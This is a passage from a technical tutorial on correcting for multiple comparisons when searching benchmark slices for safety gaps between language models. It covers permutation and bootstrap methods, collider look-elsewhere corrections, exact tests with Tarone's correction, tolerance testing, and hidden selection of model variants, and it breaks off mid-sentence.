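The result is the global p-value. Adding 1 counts the real data as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. The procedure uses only the recorded passes and fails, so it needs no new model runs and takes little computation.

Dividing each cell's difference by the square root of its number of discordant pairs puts the cells on a common scale. Suppose one cell has 9 discordant pairs that all favour A, and another has 40 that split 25 to 15. The second cell has the larger difference, 10 prompts against 9, but its local p-value is about 0.15, compared with 0.004 for the first. Division gives 3.0 for the first cell and 1.6 for the second. This scale is still uneven in very small cells, and local p-values from an exact test are a better choice.

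The evaluator has to swap whole prompts because results for the same prompt in different languages are related. Suppose a category has six prompts, and A passes and B fails all of them in both Korean and Japanese. Swapping whole prompts gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely arrangements, two of which are as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 0.031. Swapping each answer separately would treat the two languages as independent evidence. The p-value for both languages combined would then be 2/4,096, or 0.0005, which is far too small, and the p-value for the more extreme of the two cells would be 0.062, which is too large. If several prompts come from the same template, the evaluator should swap them together for the same reason.

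For the Korean fraud cell, Šidák's formula gave a global p-value of 0.59. If the gaps in any two languages have a correlation of 0.4 within a category, swapping should give about 0.53, based on the one-factor formula. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, swapping would lower the threshold only from Bonferroni's 3.53 standard errors to 3.51. It helps much more when slices overlap heavily. For the 801 length cut-offs in the previous section, the threshold was 4.0 standard errors under Bonferroni and 2.83 under Siegmund's approximation. Swapping should give a threshold close to 2.83, even if the evaluator doesn't realise that the cut-offs produce a rough curve.

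The test assumes that the prompts are independent and that, if there are no real gaps, swapping the labels would not change the probability of any pattern of results for a prompt. The second assumption is stronger than equal pass rates in every cell. For example, A and B might have the same pass rate in every language, but A might fail the same few prompts in all of them while B fails different ones in each. The test is then only approximate, though with many prompts the error is usually small because swapping preserves the number of discordant pairs in each cell and the estimated correlations between cells.

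### Naming individual cells

A small global p-value shows that the models differ somewhere. To find out where, the evaluator can compare each cell's value with the largest value from each of the 10,000 repetitions. A cell's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions whose largest value is at least as large as the cell's own.

In 1993, the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a step-down version that can find more gaps. The evaluator sorts the cells from most to least extreme and compares the first with the largest value among all 120 cells in each repetition. If the first cell's adjusted p-value is at most 0.05, the evaluator sets it aside and compares the second with the largest value among the remaining 119, using the same repetitions. The evaluator continues until a cell fails. This is Holm's procedure with thresholds that account for the correlations between cells.

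The proof is also similar to Holm's. When the evaluator first wrongly reports a cell without a real gap, all the cells without real gaps are still in the comparison, so the threshold is at least as strict as one based on those cells alone. The chance of a false finding is therefore at most 5% even when other cells have real gaps, as long as the swaps correctly reproduce the noise in the cells without them. This condition holds with two models because each cell's value depends only on its own results. It can fail if the evaluator shuffles the labels of three models at once, because the third model's results then affect the shuffled gaps between the other two. The evaluator can fix this by swapping labels within each pair of models separately and applying Bonferroni across the pairs.

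If A is ten points safer than B in every cell, the step-down method may correctly flag dozens of cells. It doesn't test whether the gap in Korean fraud is larger than the overall gap, because swapping the labels removes both gaps.

### Bootstrapping the gaps within one model

An evaluator who compares a model's score on medical questions with its overall score has no second model to swap results with. Shuffling the "medical" label among the questions would assume that results on medical questions have the same distribution as results on all the others, including the same variance. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, criticise permutation methods for requiring this assumption.

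*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap instead. The paper is about checking whether a predictive model performs worse for some groups of people, but the method works the same way for slices of a benchmark. From a benchmark of n items, the evaluator draws n items at random with replacement, then calculates how far each slice's gap in the new sample is from its gap in the original benchmark. These differences approximate the unknown errors in the original gaps. The evaluator repeats this many times, records the largest difference from each sample, and finds the value that 95% of those largest differences don't exceed. This value is a margin of error that covers every slice at once. If the benchmark includes translations of its prompts, the evaluator should draw each prompt together with all its translations.

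The average of a three-item slice can change greatly from one sample to the next, so tiny slices would produce most of the largest errors and widen the margin for every slice. Cherian and Candès reduce their influence by multiplying each error by the slice's share of the items in the benchmark and again by its share in the new sample. But turning the result back into a margin then requires dividing by the square of the share, so a slice with 1% of the items would have a margin 10,000 times as wide as the whole benchmark's.

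They correct this by rescaling the errors before taking the largest. In the version they recommend, the margin is

margin = t × σ × max(P, p₀)^(3/2) / P²,

where P is the slice's share of the items, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, t comes from the rescaled bootstrap, and p₀ is a minimum share chosen in advance, such as 1%. For any slice larger than p₀, this simplifies to tσ/√P. A slice with 1% of the items then has a margin only ten times as wide as the whole benchmark's, in line with the usual square-root rule for sample sizes. Below p₀, the margin widens much faster. The price is a somewhat wider margin for the largest slices.

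One demonstration audited a method that predicts ranges meant to capture the true value 90% of the time. The input ran from 0 to 5, and the audit covered every interval between two multiples of 0.1, which makes 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 overlapping intervals. With 95% confidence, the capture rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. An evaluator could make the same kind of statement about every range of prompt lengths, including ranges picked out after seeing the results.

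The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 82% to 84% of the time with 100 items and 88% to 91% with 1,600. Tang and colleagues also object that bootstrap audits are slow on large datasets and sensitive to how the auditor resamples. They propose a method that needs no resampling and report that its coverage was closer to the intended level in their simulations.

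Cherian and Candès also examined COMPAS, a program that rates criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. They used records of 6,781 people and groups defined by race, sex and age, counting 58 groups in one part of the paper and 48 in another. They aimed to flag groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. The audit flagged nearly every group of people under 25. For African-American defendants, it found the problem mainly among the younger ones. They chose these flags using bootstrap p-values and a limit on the false discovery rate, a weaker guarantee than simultaneous bounds. For a different measure, the share of high-risk defendants who did reoffend, they calculated intervals that hold for all groups at once.

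### Infinitely many slices

The bootstrap can also cover an infinite collection of slices, such as every possible range of prompt lengths, if the collection has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. This dimension measures the collection's flexibility as the largest number of items it can divide in every possible way. For ranges of length, it is 2. A range can pick out neither, either or both of two prompts with different lengths, but with three prompts it can't include the shortest and longest while leaving out the middle one. With 900 prompts, ranges of length give at most 405,450 different non-empty slices, compared with 2⁹⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets. Rectangles, such as ranges of both length and difficulty, also satisfy the condition, but the collection of all subsets doesn't, because it always includes a slice of exactly the items that the model failed.

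Cherian and Candès extend the method to some collections that don't meet this condition by using smooth weights, like the soft-edged slices in the previous section. For certain families of smooth functions, searching over infinitely many weightings reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix for each bootstrap sample. From 1,000 data points, they obtained a lower bound of 84.0% on the capture rate for a weighting that approximated three separate intervals. In large samples, such bounds hold for all weightings in the family at once with at least 90% confidence. This version doesn't include the rescaling for small slices, which they found required too much computation.

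### General searches at particle colliders

Particle physicists have run very large searches of this kind. They sort collisions into classes by the particles produced, such as two muons and an electron, and scan one or more distributions in each class for anything unexpected.

Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0 fb⁻¹ at CDF*, scanned 5,036 mass distributions in 399 classes, using data from the Tevatron collider. They report that simulating every distribution would have taken too much computing, so they used an approximate formula for the correction within each distribution and ran simulations only where it gave at least 4.5 sigma. They then applied Šidák's formula across all 5,036 distributions, as if these were independent. Grosso and colleagues instead describe the 2008 search as simulating the full analysis in every class.

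One bump remained significant, at 5.7 sigma within its distribution and 4.1 sigma after the full correction. The physicists attributed it to a known flaw in their simulation of jets, which are sprays of particles, rather than to a new particle. Xie (2008), in *Global Search for New Physics at CDF*, explains that the bumps in the real data were generally more significant than expected because the simulation didn't reproduce the background perfectly. In a separate comparison of 19,650 distributions, 555 differed significantly from the simulation even after a correction for the number of distributions, mostly because of the same flaw. Repeating a search on fake data can't correct for errors in how the fake data were made. Swapping labels avoids this problem because it uses the models' own results.

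At the Large Hadron Collider, the ATLAS Collaboration (2018), in *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena*, repeated its scan on simulated data, covering all 686 classes each time. The distributions contained 518,320 regions, many of them overlapping, where an excess or deficit could appear. In the mass scan, only 15% of the repetitions had a local p-value below 0.0001 in any class. This implies a trials factor of about 1,500, far smaller than the number of regions.

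The simulations also showed that false alarms cluster. In 2% of the repetitions, at least three classes had p-values below 0.0001. If the classes were independent, with the same 15% chance of at least one p-value that low, this would happen only about 0.06% of the time. The clustering comes from uncertainties that affect many classes at once, such as the detector's energy calibration. ATLAS allowed for 35 such experimental sources by drawing one random error for each source in every repetition and applying it to all the classes. Swapping a prompt in all ten languages together likewise preserves shared noise.

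CMS, the other large general-purpose detector at the collider, has a similar search called MUSiC. *Search for new phenomena in leptonic final states at CMS* (2021) lists 498 classes that don't overlap, plus 571 and 530 in two overlapping schemes. According to *MUSiC* (2020), the search uses simulation instead of a formula because neighbouring bins are correlated and the uncertainties have an irregular shape. The physicists ran 10,000 repetitions for each class to correct for the search within it. They then compared the whole distribution of corrected p-values with the simulated one, which can reveal a problem that causes small deviations in many classes.

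Both collaborations deleted a known process from the simulation to check that their searches could find a real effect. When ATLAS left out the joint production of W and Z bosons, one of its scans found a significant deviation in about 80% of simulated datasets. An evaluator can do something similar by changing some of model B's passes to failures in one cell and counting how often the search finds the planted gap.

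### Few prompts, rare results and shared errors

Translating 50 prompts into ten languages produces 500 answers per model but only 50 independent prompts. If those prompts come from ten templates, the evaluator has only ten groups to swap. Even if all ten favour A in one language, the smallest possible local p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 120 independent cells like this, chance could produce such a result somewhere about 21% of the time. More repetitions wouldn't help, because the number of templates sets the limit.

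Rarer results need more repetitions. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated global p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, which is precise enough for most purposes. If none of the repetitions matches the real result, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the p-value is below about 0.0003. Estimating a five-sigma p-value to within 10% would take about 350 million repetitions.

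Swapping and bootstrapping allow for randomness that affects each prompt separately, such as the random sampling of a model's answers. They don't allow for an error that affects a whole slice and stays the same in every repetition, such as a poor Korean translator or an automated judge that misreads one model's style of refusal in Korean. The evaluator would see a real difference in scores that had nothing to do with safety. The bump that CDF's physicists traced to their simulation had a similar cause.

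Errors shared across a cell's prompts, such as those from a translator or judge, matter more as the number of prompts grows. Suppose they typically shift a cell's gap by 5 percentage points. With 50 prompts and 15 discordant pairs, a gap of 27 points appears to be 3.5 standard errors from zero, but is only 2.9 once the shared error is included. With 500 prompts and 150 discordant pairs, a gap of 8.6 points also appears to be 3.5 standard errors from zero, but is only 1.5 after the same correction. To measure the shared error, the evaluator has to repeat part of the evaluation with other translators or judges.

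## Small counts, unequal slices and gaps that are never exactly zero

Many of the thresholds so far were in standard errors, which assumes that chance gaps follow a bell curve. But passes and fails are whole numbers, and in a cell of 50 prompts the gap depends on only a handful of discordant pairs, where one model passes and the other fails. The bell curve fits such small counts poorly in its far tails, where the threshold for a search over 120 cells lies.

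### Exact tests on few discordant pairs

Statisticians call the coin-toss calculation for the Korean fraud cell McNemar's exact test. An approximate version calculates the number of standard errors from the discordant pairs, as before, and uses the bell curve to convert it to a p-value. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 17 models' results in Chinese and English, uses this version. The choice of version can change which cells pass the corrected threshold in a search. If 23 discordant pairs split 20 to 3, the approximate test gives 17/√23 = 3.54 standard errors and a p-value of 0.00039, which passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00042 for 120 cells. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.00049, which is above the threshold.

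For a single test at the 5% level, the approximation does little harm. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of results. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%. The exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%, so it misses more real differences than necessary. The paper recommends the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

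That advice is less safe at the stricter thresholds that a search requires. When 12 discordant pairs all favour one model, the mid-p value is 0.00024, which passes the 120-cell threshold. But two equally good models would produce such a split, in either direction, with probability 0.00049. If all 120 cells had 12 discordant pairs and were independent, the family-wise error rate would be 5.7%. This is only slightly above 5%, but the exact test, unlike the mid-p test, guarantees that the rate stays within 5%.

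Error bars have similar problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a model passes every item in a slice, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, or Wilson's interval for a single pass rate, but neither corrects for a search over many slices.

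### Tarone's correction

An exact test also has a smallest possible p-value. With n discordant pairs, the two-sided p-value is smallest when all of them favour the same model, and it is then 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.00049 for 12 pairs and 0.00024 for 13, so a cell needs at least 13 discordant pairs to pass the 120-cell threshold of 0.00042.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies the exact test with Holm's procedure to 40 comparisons. The first threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which requires at least 11 discordant pairs, so the two results would have to disagree on more than half of a 20-item set.

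A cell that can't reach the threshold can't cause a false alarm either, so counting it in the correction wastes part of the 5%. Tarone proposed a remedy in 1990, which Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, set out formally:

1. For each cell, calculate the smallest possible p-value.
2. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, count the cells whose smallest possible p-value is at most 0.05/k.
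3. Stop at the first k that is at least as large as the count, and use 0.05/k as the threshold.

Suppose only 30 of the 120 cells have 11 or more discordant pairs. The other 90 can't produce a p-value below 0.00195, the smallest possible with ten discordant pairs. At k = 29 the threshold is 0.00172, which 30 cells can reach, so the count still exceeds k. At k = 30 the threshold is 0.00167, which the same 30 cells can reach, so the count equals k and the procedure stops. Each of those 30 cells has at most a 0.00167 chance of a false alarm and the others have none, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however the cells' results depend on one another.

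In a cell with 15 discordant pairs, a split of 14 to 1 is now significant, with an adjusted p-value of 30 × 0.00098 = 0.029. The Korean fraud cell, which split 13 to 2, still isn't significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.22.

Dropping 90 cells after seeing the data is legitimate because the smallest possible p-value for a cell depends on how many discordant pairs it has, not on which model those pairs favour. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) gives the same justification for a related exact test. Dropping the cells with the smallest gaps would not be legitimate. The dropped cells remain untested, so the lack of a finding there is not evidence that the models are equally safe in those cells.

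An odd flaw in Tarone's procedure is that a finding can lose significance when the evaluator accepts a higher error rate. For example, one cell might have many discordant pairs and a p-value of 0.04, while nine others have five discordant pairs each, so their smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, only the first cell could reach 0.05, so the procedure stops at k = 1, the threshold is 0.05 and the gap is significant. At 7%, all ten cells could reach 0.07, so the procedure moves on to k = 2, the threshold drops to 0.035 and the gap is no longer significant.

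Zhu and Guo avoid this by using every possible p-value in each cell instead of just the smallest. The adjusted p-value for a cell with local p-value p is

sum over all cells of P(that cell's p-value is at most p, if it has no real gap).

Suppose ten of the 30 cells have 14 discordant pairs, ten have 12 and ten have 11. A split of 13 to 1 has a p-value of 0.0018, just above Tarone's threshold. A cell with 12 pairs can't produce a p-value between 0.00049 and 0.0063, so it adds only 0.00049 to the sum. Each cell with 14 pairs adds 0.0018, and each with 11 adds 0.00098. The total is 0.033, which is below 0.05, so the gap is significant. This method never finds fewer gaps than Tarone's, is valid however the cells depend on each other, and has a step-by-step version like Holm's.

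### How slice size affects what gets reported

Real benchmarks are rarely divided as evenly as the 120-cell grid. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues note that some categories have fewer than three problems. In a category with two problems, the gap between two models can only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points.

If 30% of the items are discordant and there is no real gap, the standard error of the gap on n items is √(0.30/n). That is 12 percentage points for 20 items and 2.4 for 500. Among 40 independent slices, the largest chance gap would typically be about 30 points if each slice had 20 items and about 6 if each had 500. A list sorted by raw gap will therefore usually have small slices at the top.

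Sorting by p-value has the opposite bias. If every slice has the same real gap of 5 points, that gap is 0.4 standard errors on 20 items, 2 on 500 and 4 on 2,000, so the largest slices come first. In this invented case, three slices come from a search over 120:

| Slice | Items | Discordant pairs | Gap | Local p-value | Lower limit for the gap, corrected for 120 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili legal advice | 20 | 7 to 1 | 30 points | 0.070 | Below 0 |
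| Korean fraud | 200 | 45 to 15 | 15 points | 0.00013 | 1.9 points |
| English, all topics | 2,000 | 340 to 240 | 5 points | 0.00004 | 0.8 points |

Ranking by raw gap would put Swahili legal advice first, although its gap isn't significant even as a single test. Ranking by p-value would put English first, although its gap is the smallest. Ranking by the last column, which subtracts 3.53 standard errors from each gap, puts Korean fraud first. This order is the most useful for finding serious weaknesses because it favours gaps that are both large and well measured.

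The ranking also determines what counts as "at least as extreme" in the global p-value. An evaluator who ranks by raw gap and calibrates the search by swapping labels has to record the largest raw gap from each repetition. Those gaps would come mostly from small slices, and they would set a threshold that a 15-point gap on 200 items could hardly pass. Cherian and Candès had to rescale their bootstrap margins for much the same reason.

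### When no gap is exactly zero

All these p-values assume a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference, which can be realistic in particle physics. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* describes a search for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon, designed to detect it at a rate of 1 in 10¹² decays. Known physics allowed a rate of at most about 1 in 10¹⁷, which was 100,000 times too rare to detect, so the null hypothesis was effectively exact. The detector simulation was less accurate, and physicists put much of their effort into calibrating it.

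Two language models with different training almost certainly have slightly different true pass rates in every cell. No theory predicts, for example, that they will decline exactly the same share of Korean fraud requests. Within one model, a language can score below English because the translations are clumsy, and medical questions can score below the overall average because they are harder. A grader that misreads some refusals adds another gap.

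With enough items, a test will detect any of these differences. If the real gap is 2 points and 30% of items are discordant, a cell with about 9,300 items has an even chance of passing the 120-cell threshold, and a cell with 50,000 is almost certain to pass. Correcting for 1,200 cells instead of 120 only raises the number of items needed for an even chance to about 12,600. The trials factor reduces the risk of reporting noise as a gap, but it can't filter out real gaps that may be too small to matter, because it converts one probability into another and both assume that there are no real gaps.

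*XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests in several programming languages, compared leading models in pairs across 25 settings. After Holm's correction, 56 of the 90 gaps were significant. A developer choosing a model would still need to know which of those 56 gaps are large enough to matter.

### What the p-value covers

Whether more items help depends on where the error comes from. A recorded pass or fail depends on which items the evaluator chose, which answer the model happened to generate, and how the grader judged it.

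*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* splits a model's score on an item into its average over many possible answers and the noise in one particular answer. If each model answers each item once, both the choice of items and the noise in the answers affect the discordant pairs. An ordinary paired test therefore accounts for both without separating them, provided the items are independent. When the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the p-value covers only the choice of items, as Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*.

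The noise from sampling answers can be large even when the total score looks stable. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a retest of Opus 5 on 18 flawed items that it should have rejected. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched. Half the share of changed verdicts estimates the variance due to sampling answers. That gives 0.19 here, out of a total variance of about 0.25 for a single pass-or-fail result. This was the least stable of eight such retests, and at least 15 of 18 verdicts matched in each of the others.

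As in the temperature example, averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise, but the evaluator must average them before testing. Suppose again that item choice contributes 60% of the variance and answer sampling 40%, and that the evaluator collects ten answers to each of 50 prompts. The variance of the average gap is then proportional to (0.6 + 0.4/10)/50 = 0.0128. Treating the 500 answers as separate items gives 1/500 = 0.002, which makes the standard error about 2.5 times too small, so a chance gap of two standard errors would look like five.

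Random mistakes by the grader are also part of the results, so the p-value covers them, but they make real gaps harder to find. If the grader reverses 5% of verdicts at random, every gap shrinks by a tenth on average. Neither the exact test nor resampling covers consistent mistakes. If both models decline 80% of Korean requests, but the grader misses 10% of B's refusals and only 2% of A's, the evaluator will measure a gap of about 6 points where none exists.

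| Source of error | Covered by the p-value | Shrinks with more items |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes, if they are independent | Yes |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes, if each item has newly sampled answers | Yes |
| Random grading mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader consistently harsher on one model | No | No |
| Poor translation throughout one language | No | No |

### Testing against a tolerance

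An evaluator who wants to ignore trivial gaps can test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, which is the largest gap judged not to matter. In a large slice, the test statistic is simply

(gap − tolerance) / standard error,

and the p-value is one-sided. With a tolerance of 2 points, the English slice in the earlier table has a statistic of (5 − 2)/1.2 = 2.5 and a p-value of 0.006, far from significant in a search of 120 slices. Korean fraud has (15 − 2)/3.7 = 3.5 and a p-value of 0.00024, or 0.029 after Bonferroni. If the real gap is below the tolerance, adding items now makes a false alarm less likely. The search still needs a correction, because a slice whose real gap equals the tolerance has the full 5% chance of a false alarm.

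Fairness auditors have moved in this direction too. The method Tang and colleagues proposed in early 2026 used a tolerance to flag groups, but certified a model as fair if the data were consistent with exactly zero disparity, which is easier to achieve with a small dataset. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead uses a tolerance in both of its procedures. One certifies violations while keeping false accusations rare, and the other is an early-warning screen that accepts more false alarms so that it misses fewer violations.

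The certification test compares how well the data fit the best-fitting disparity within the tolerance with how well they fit the best-fitting disparity of any size in the harmful direction. Its threshold is set for the hardest case, a disparity exactly equal to the tolerance. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is 5% in that case and approaches zero for any smaller disparity.

Tang and colleagues tested both procedures on simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 separate groups. The tolerance was 0.25 standard deviations, and they corrected for the number of groups with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. The table shows how often an audit falsely flagged at least one group when the data followed a bell curve and every group had the same acceptable disparity:

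| True disparity in every group | Certification test | Student's t-test | Most sensitive screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 3% | 70% |
| 0.25 (equal to the tolerance) | 5% | 3% | 90% |

When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, the certification test found 29% of the violations and the screen found 59%. When the excess was 0.50, they found 91% and 95%. The screen is therefore useful only if someone follows up its warnings with new data. Each figure comes from 100 simulated audits, so the 5% figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

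The guarantee for several groups at once applies only if the groups don't overlap and the reference value is known. It relies on independence, which translated prompts and overlapping topics violate. An evaluator can instead calculate the tolerance p-value for each slice from paired results and apply Holm's procedure, which is valid under any dependence between the p-values.

Whether a gap counts as a violation can depend on the chosen tolerance. In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues found with 90% confidence that, among defendants rated high-risk, the share who reoffended was at least 2.5 points higher for African-Americans than for Caucasians. This shows a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3. The 2.5-point lower bound is probably somewhat too high, because the method treats the Caucasian figure as almost exactly known, although it is also an estimate from the same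 dataset.

How large a gap matters depends on the harm, so statistics can't determine it. Three points may be unacceptable for weapons requests and unimportant for rude jokes. The people responsible for deploying or regulating the model should consult those who would bear the harm, such as Korean-speaking users, and set a tolerance for each category before anyone sees the results. The developer has an interest in a loose tolerance, and an evaluator who already knows the gaps could choose a tolerance that produces either verdict. If the parties can't agree, the evaluator can publish the corrected lower limit for each gap for readers to compare with their own tolerance.

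The evaluator's job is to say which tolerances the data can test. With 500 prompts per cell and 150 discordant pairs, a gap has to exceed the tolerance by about 8 points to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 120 cells. Showing that a gap is smaller than the tolerance takes a separate test, which also needs many items. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports such a test with a 2-point tolerance on 1,037 questions, but not on an official 77-question exam, which was too short. Consistent measurement errors need a separate allowance. If regrading a sample by hand shows that the grader could shift a gap by up to 3 points, an evaluator with a tolerance of 5 points should test against 8.

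## Slices defined or reported after seeing the results

The corrections so far assume a known search, such as a list of cells or a range of lengths. But an evaluator may decide what counts as the search only after seeing the results, and a reader may never learn how large it was.

Suppose the Korean fraud cell on the 120-cell grid has a local p-value of 0.004. If the evaluator counts all 120 cells, Šidák's formula gives a global p-value of 0.38. The global p-value drops to 0.047 if the evaluator presents the cell as part of a study of Korean across 12 categories, and to 0.039 if they present it as part of a study of fraud across ten languages. Each calculation is correct for the family of comparisons it covers, so a global p-value means little until the evaluator states the family. An honest evaluator includes every comparison they would have reported if it had been the striking one.

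### Three levels of "elsewhere"

Physicists have to make the same choice. In their 2026 review, Grosso and colleagues distinguish three levels of "elsewhere": one scan, several analyses, and the work of a whole laboratory. Each level has a counterpart in evaluation. The table shows how the global p-value changes for a cell with a local p-value of 0.0001, assuming all comparisons are independent.

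| Level in physics | Counterpart in evaluation | Comparisons | Global p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | One grid of 120 cells for two models | 120 | 0.012 |
| Several analyses | The same grid with five prompt formats | 600 | 0.058 |
| A whole laboratory | An institute that does this for 20 pairs of models a year | 12,000 | 0.70 |

The number of comparisons to correct for depends on who selected the result. An evaluator who tried five prompt formats and reports the most striking cell has to correct for 600 comparisons. A journalist who reads all of the institute's reports and writes about the most alarming cell has selected from 12,000.

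The institute would gain little by applying the third level to every report. A cell would then need at least 19 discordant pairs, all favouring the same model, and the verdict on one model would depend on how many unrelated models the institute had tested that year.

### Slices built from the data

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, an early example of software that searches for weak slices automatically. It finds groups of examples on which a classifier has an unusually high loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, without the user having to name the groups. The program starts with slices defined by one property, such as "country = Germany", and adds more properties to slices it has not flagged.

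For each slice, Slice Finder calculates an effect size, which is the difference in average loss between the slice and all other examples, measured in standard deviations. It discards slices whose effect size is below a chosen minimum and tests the rest for significance, starting with those that have the fewest properties and the most examples. It stops after finding as many slices as the user requested.

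The number of tests is unknown at the start, so Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a method that Foster and Stine published in 2008. The program begins with an error budget, for example 0.05. If it tests a slice at level a and finds nothing, it loses a/(1 − a) from the budget. If the result is significant, it gains up to 0.05. Slice Finder stakes the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems come early. A short run might go as follows:

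| Test | Budget before | Level of the test | p-value | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 0.300 | 0 |

The first two findings make the next test more lenient, and the first failure ends the search. A more cautious policy would risk only part of the budget on each test.

Chung and colleagues state the guarantee as a limit on the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings. This can't be quite right, because if no slice has a real problem, every finding is false and the ratio is 1. Foster and Stine's definition avoids this by adding a constant to the denominator.

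A more serious problem is that the correction accounts only for slices that reach the significance test, after the program has used the same data to discard those with small effects. For a slice of n examples that is much smaller than the rest of the data, the gap in standard errors is roughly the effect size times √n. The experiments used a minimum effect size of 0.4, so a slice of 25 examples is tested only if its gap is at least 0.4 × 5 = 2 standard errors. Its one-sided p-value is then at most 0.023, so it automatically passes if it is the first slice tested, at a threshold of 0.048.

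Among 1,000 independent slices of this size with no real problem, about 23 would reach the test by chance. All of them would pass, and each would add to the budget. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover every slice considered. Large slices are safer, because with 400 examples the minimum effect size is 8 standard errors, which chance almost never produces. A user could instead discard slices by number of examples alone, which doesn't depend on the results, or calibrate the whole search, including the effect-size filter, by resampling.

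Later tools don't necessarily correct for the search. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) describes a faster program that flags every slice with a p-value below 0.01. The paper mentions no adjustment for the number of slices, and it notes that another tool, SliceLine, gives no measure of uncertainty. On a dataset about electricity, AutoSlicer's exhaustive search examined 30,000 slices and reported 317 after removing flagged slices that lay inside others. If none of the 30,000 had a real problem, a threshold of 0.01 could still flag about 300 before that removal. On census data, the search reported 303 of 63,861 slices, and chance alone could flag about 640 before removal. From these counts, users can't tell how many findings were real, and they have little reason to trust any single one.

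An evaluator might also build a slice from the data, for example by reading a model's failures, noticing that several mention a bank, and defining a slice of "requests involving banks". The family of possible slices then includes every other pattern the evaluator could have noticed, which no one can list. The evaluator therefore can't calculate a reliable trials factor from the same items and needs to test the slice on new ones.

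### Searches the reader cannot see

A developer can also search in private and publish only the best result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study developers who score several variants of a model and submit the best one to a public leaderboard. Their reference case is Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before release. Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many the developer could have tested without undermining the published lead.

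The null hypothesis is that no variant is truly better than the rival model beside it on the leaderboard. The largest lead is most likely to arise by chance if every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so the method assumes this worst case. It also needs two correlations between scores: ρ_w between two variants, and ρ_b between a variant and the rival. The correlation between two variants' leads over the rival is then

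r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b) / (2 − 2ρ_b).

If ρ_w = ρ_b, then r = 1/2, as in the comparison of nine languages with English. If the variants are nearly identical, r approaches 1 and extra variants have almost no effect on the threshold. Putting r into the one-factor formula gives the threshold for any number of variants. Because the variants are hidden, the result is a curve showing, for each assumed value of ρ_w, the largest number of variants at which a lead still passes the threshold.

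With ρ_b = 0.5, 27 variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on ρ_w. The lead must then be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single model and 2.9 for 27 independent ones. If some pairs of variants are more alike than others, the safe choice for ρ_w is the lowest correlation between any two, because averaging could mask one unusual variant that adds an extra chance of a high score.

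The correlation is easy to get wrong because it depends on how the scores are weighted and which units are treated as random. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the questions together, the typical correlation between the variants' results was about 0.9. But when a leaderboard averages the two test scores with equal weight, the smaller test contributes 91% of the noise. The variants agreed much less on mathematics, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen instead treated whole subjects in the knowledge test as the random units. An evaluator who averages large and small cells with equal weight faces the same problem.

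They then audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than the next-ranked model from another developer. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even as a single test. The median lead was just 0.17 standard errors, which is unsurprising because a ranking puts models with similar scores side by side. Hidden selection could therefore change the verdict on only three claims:

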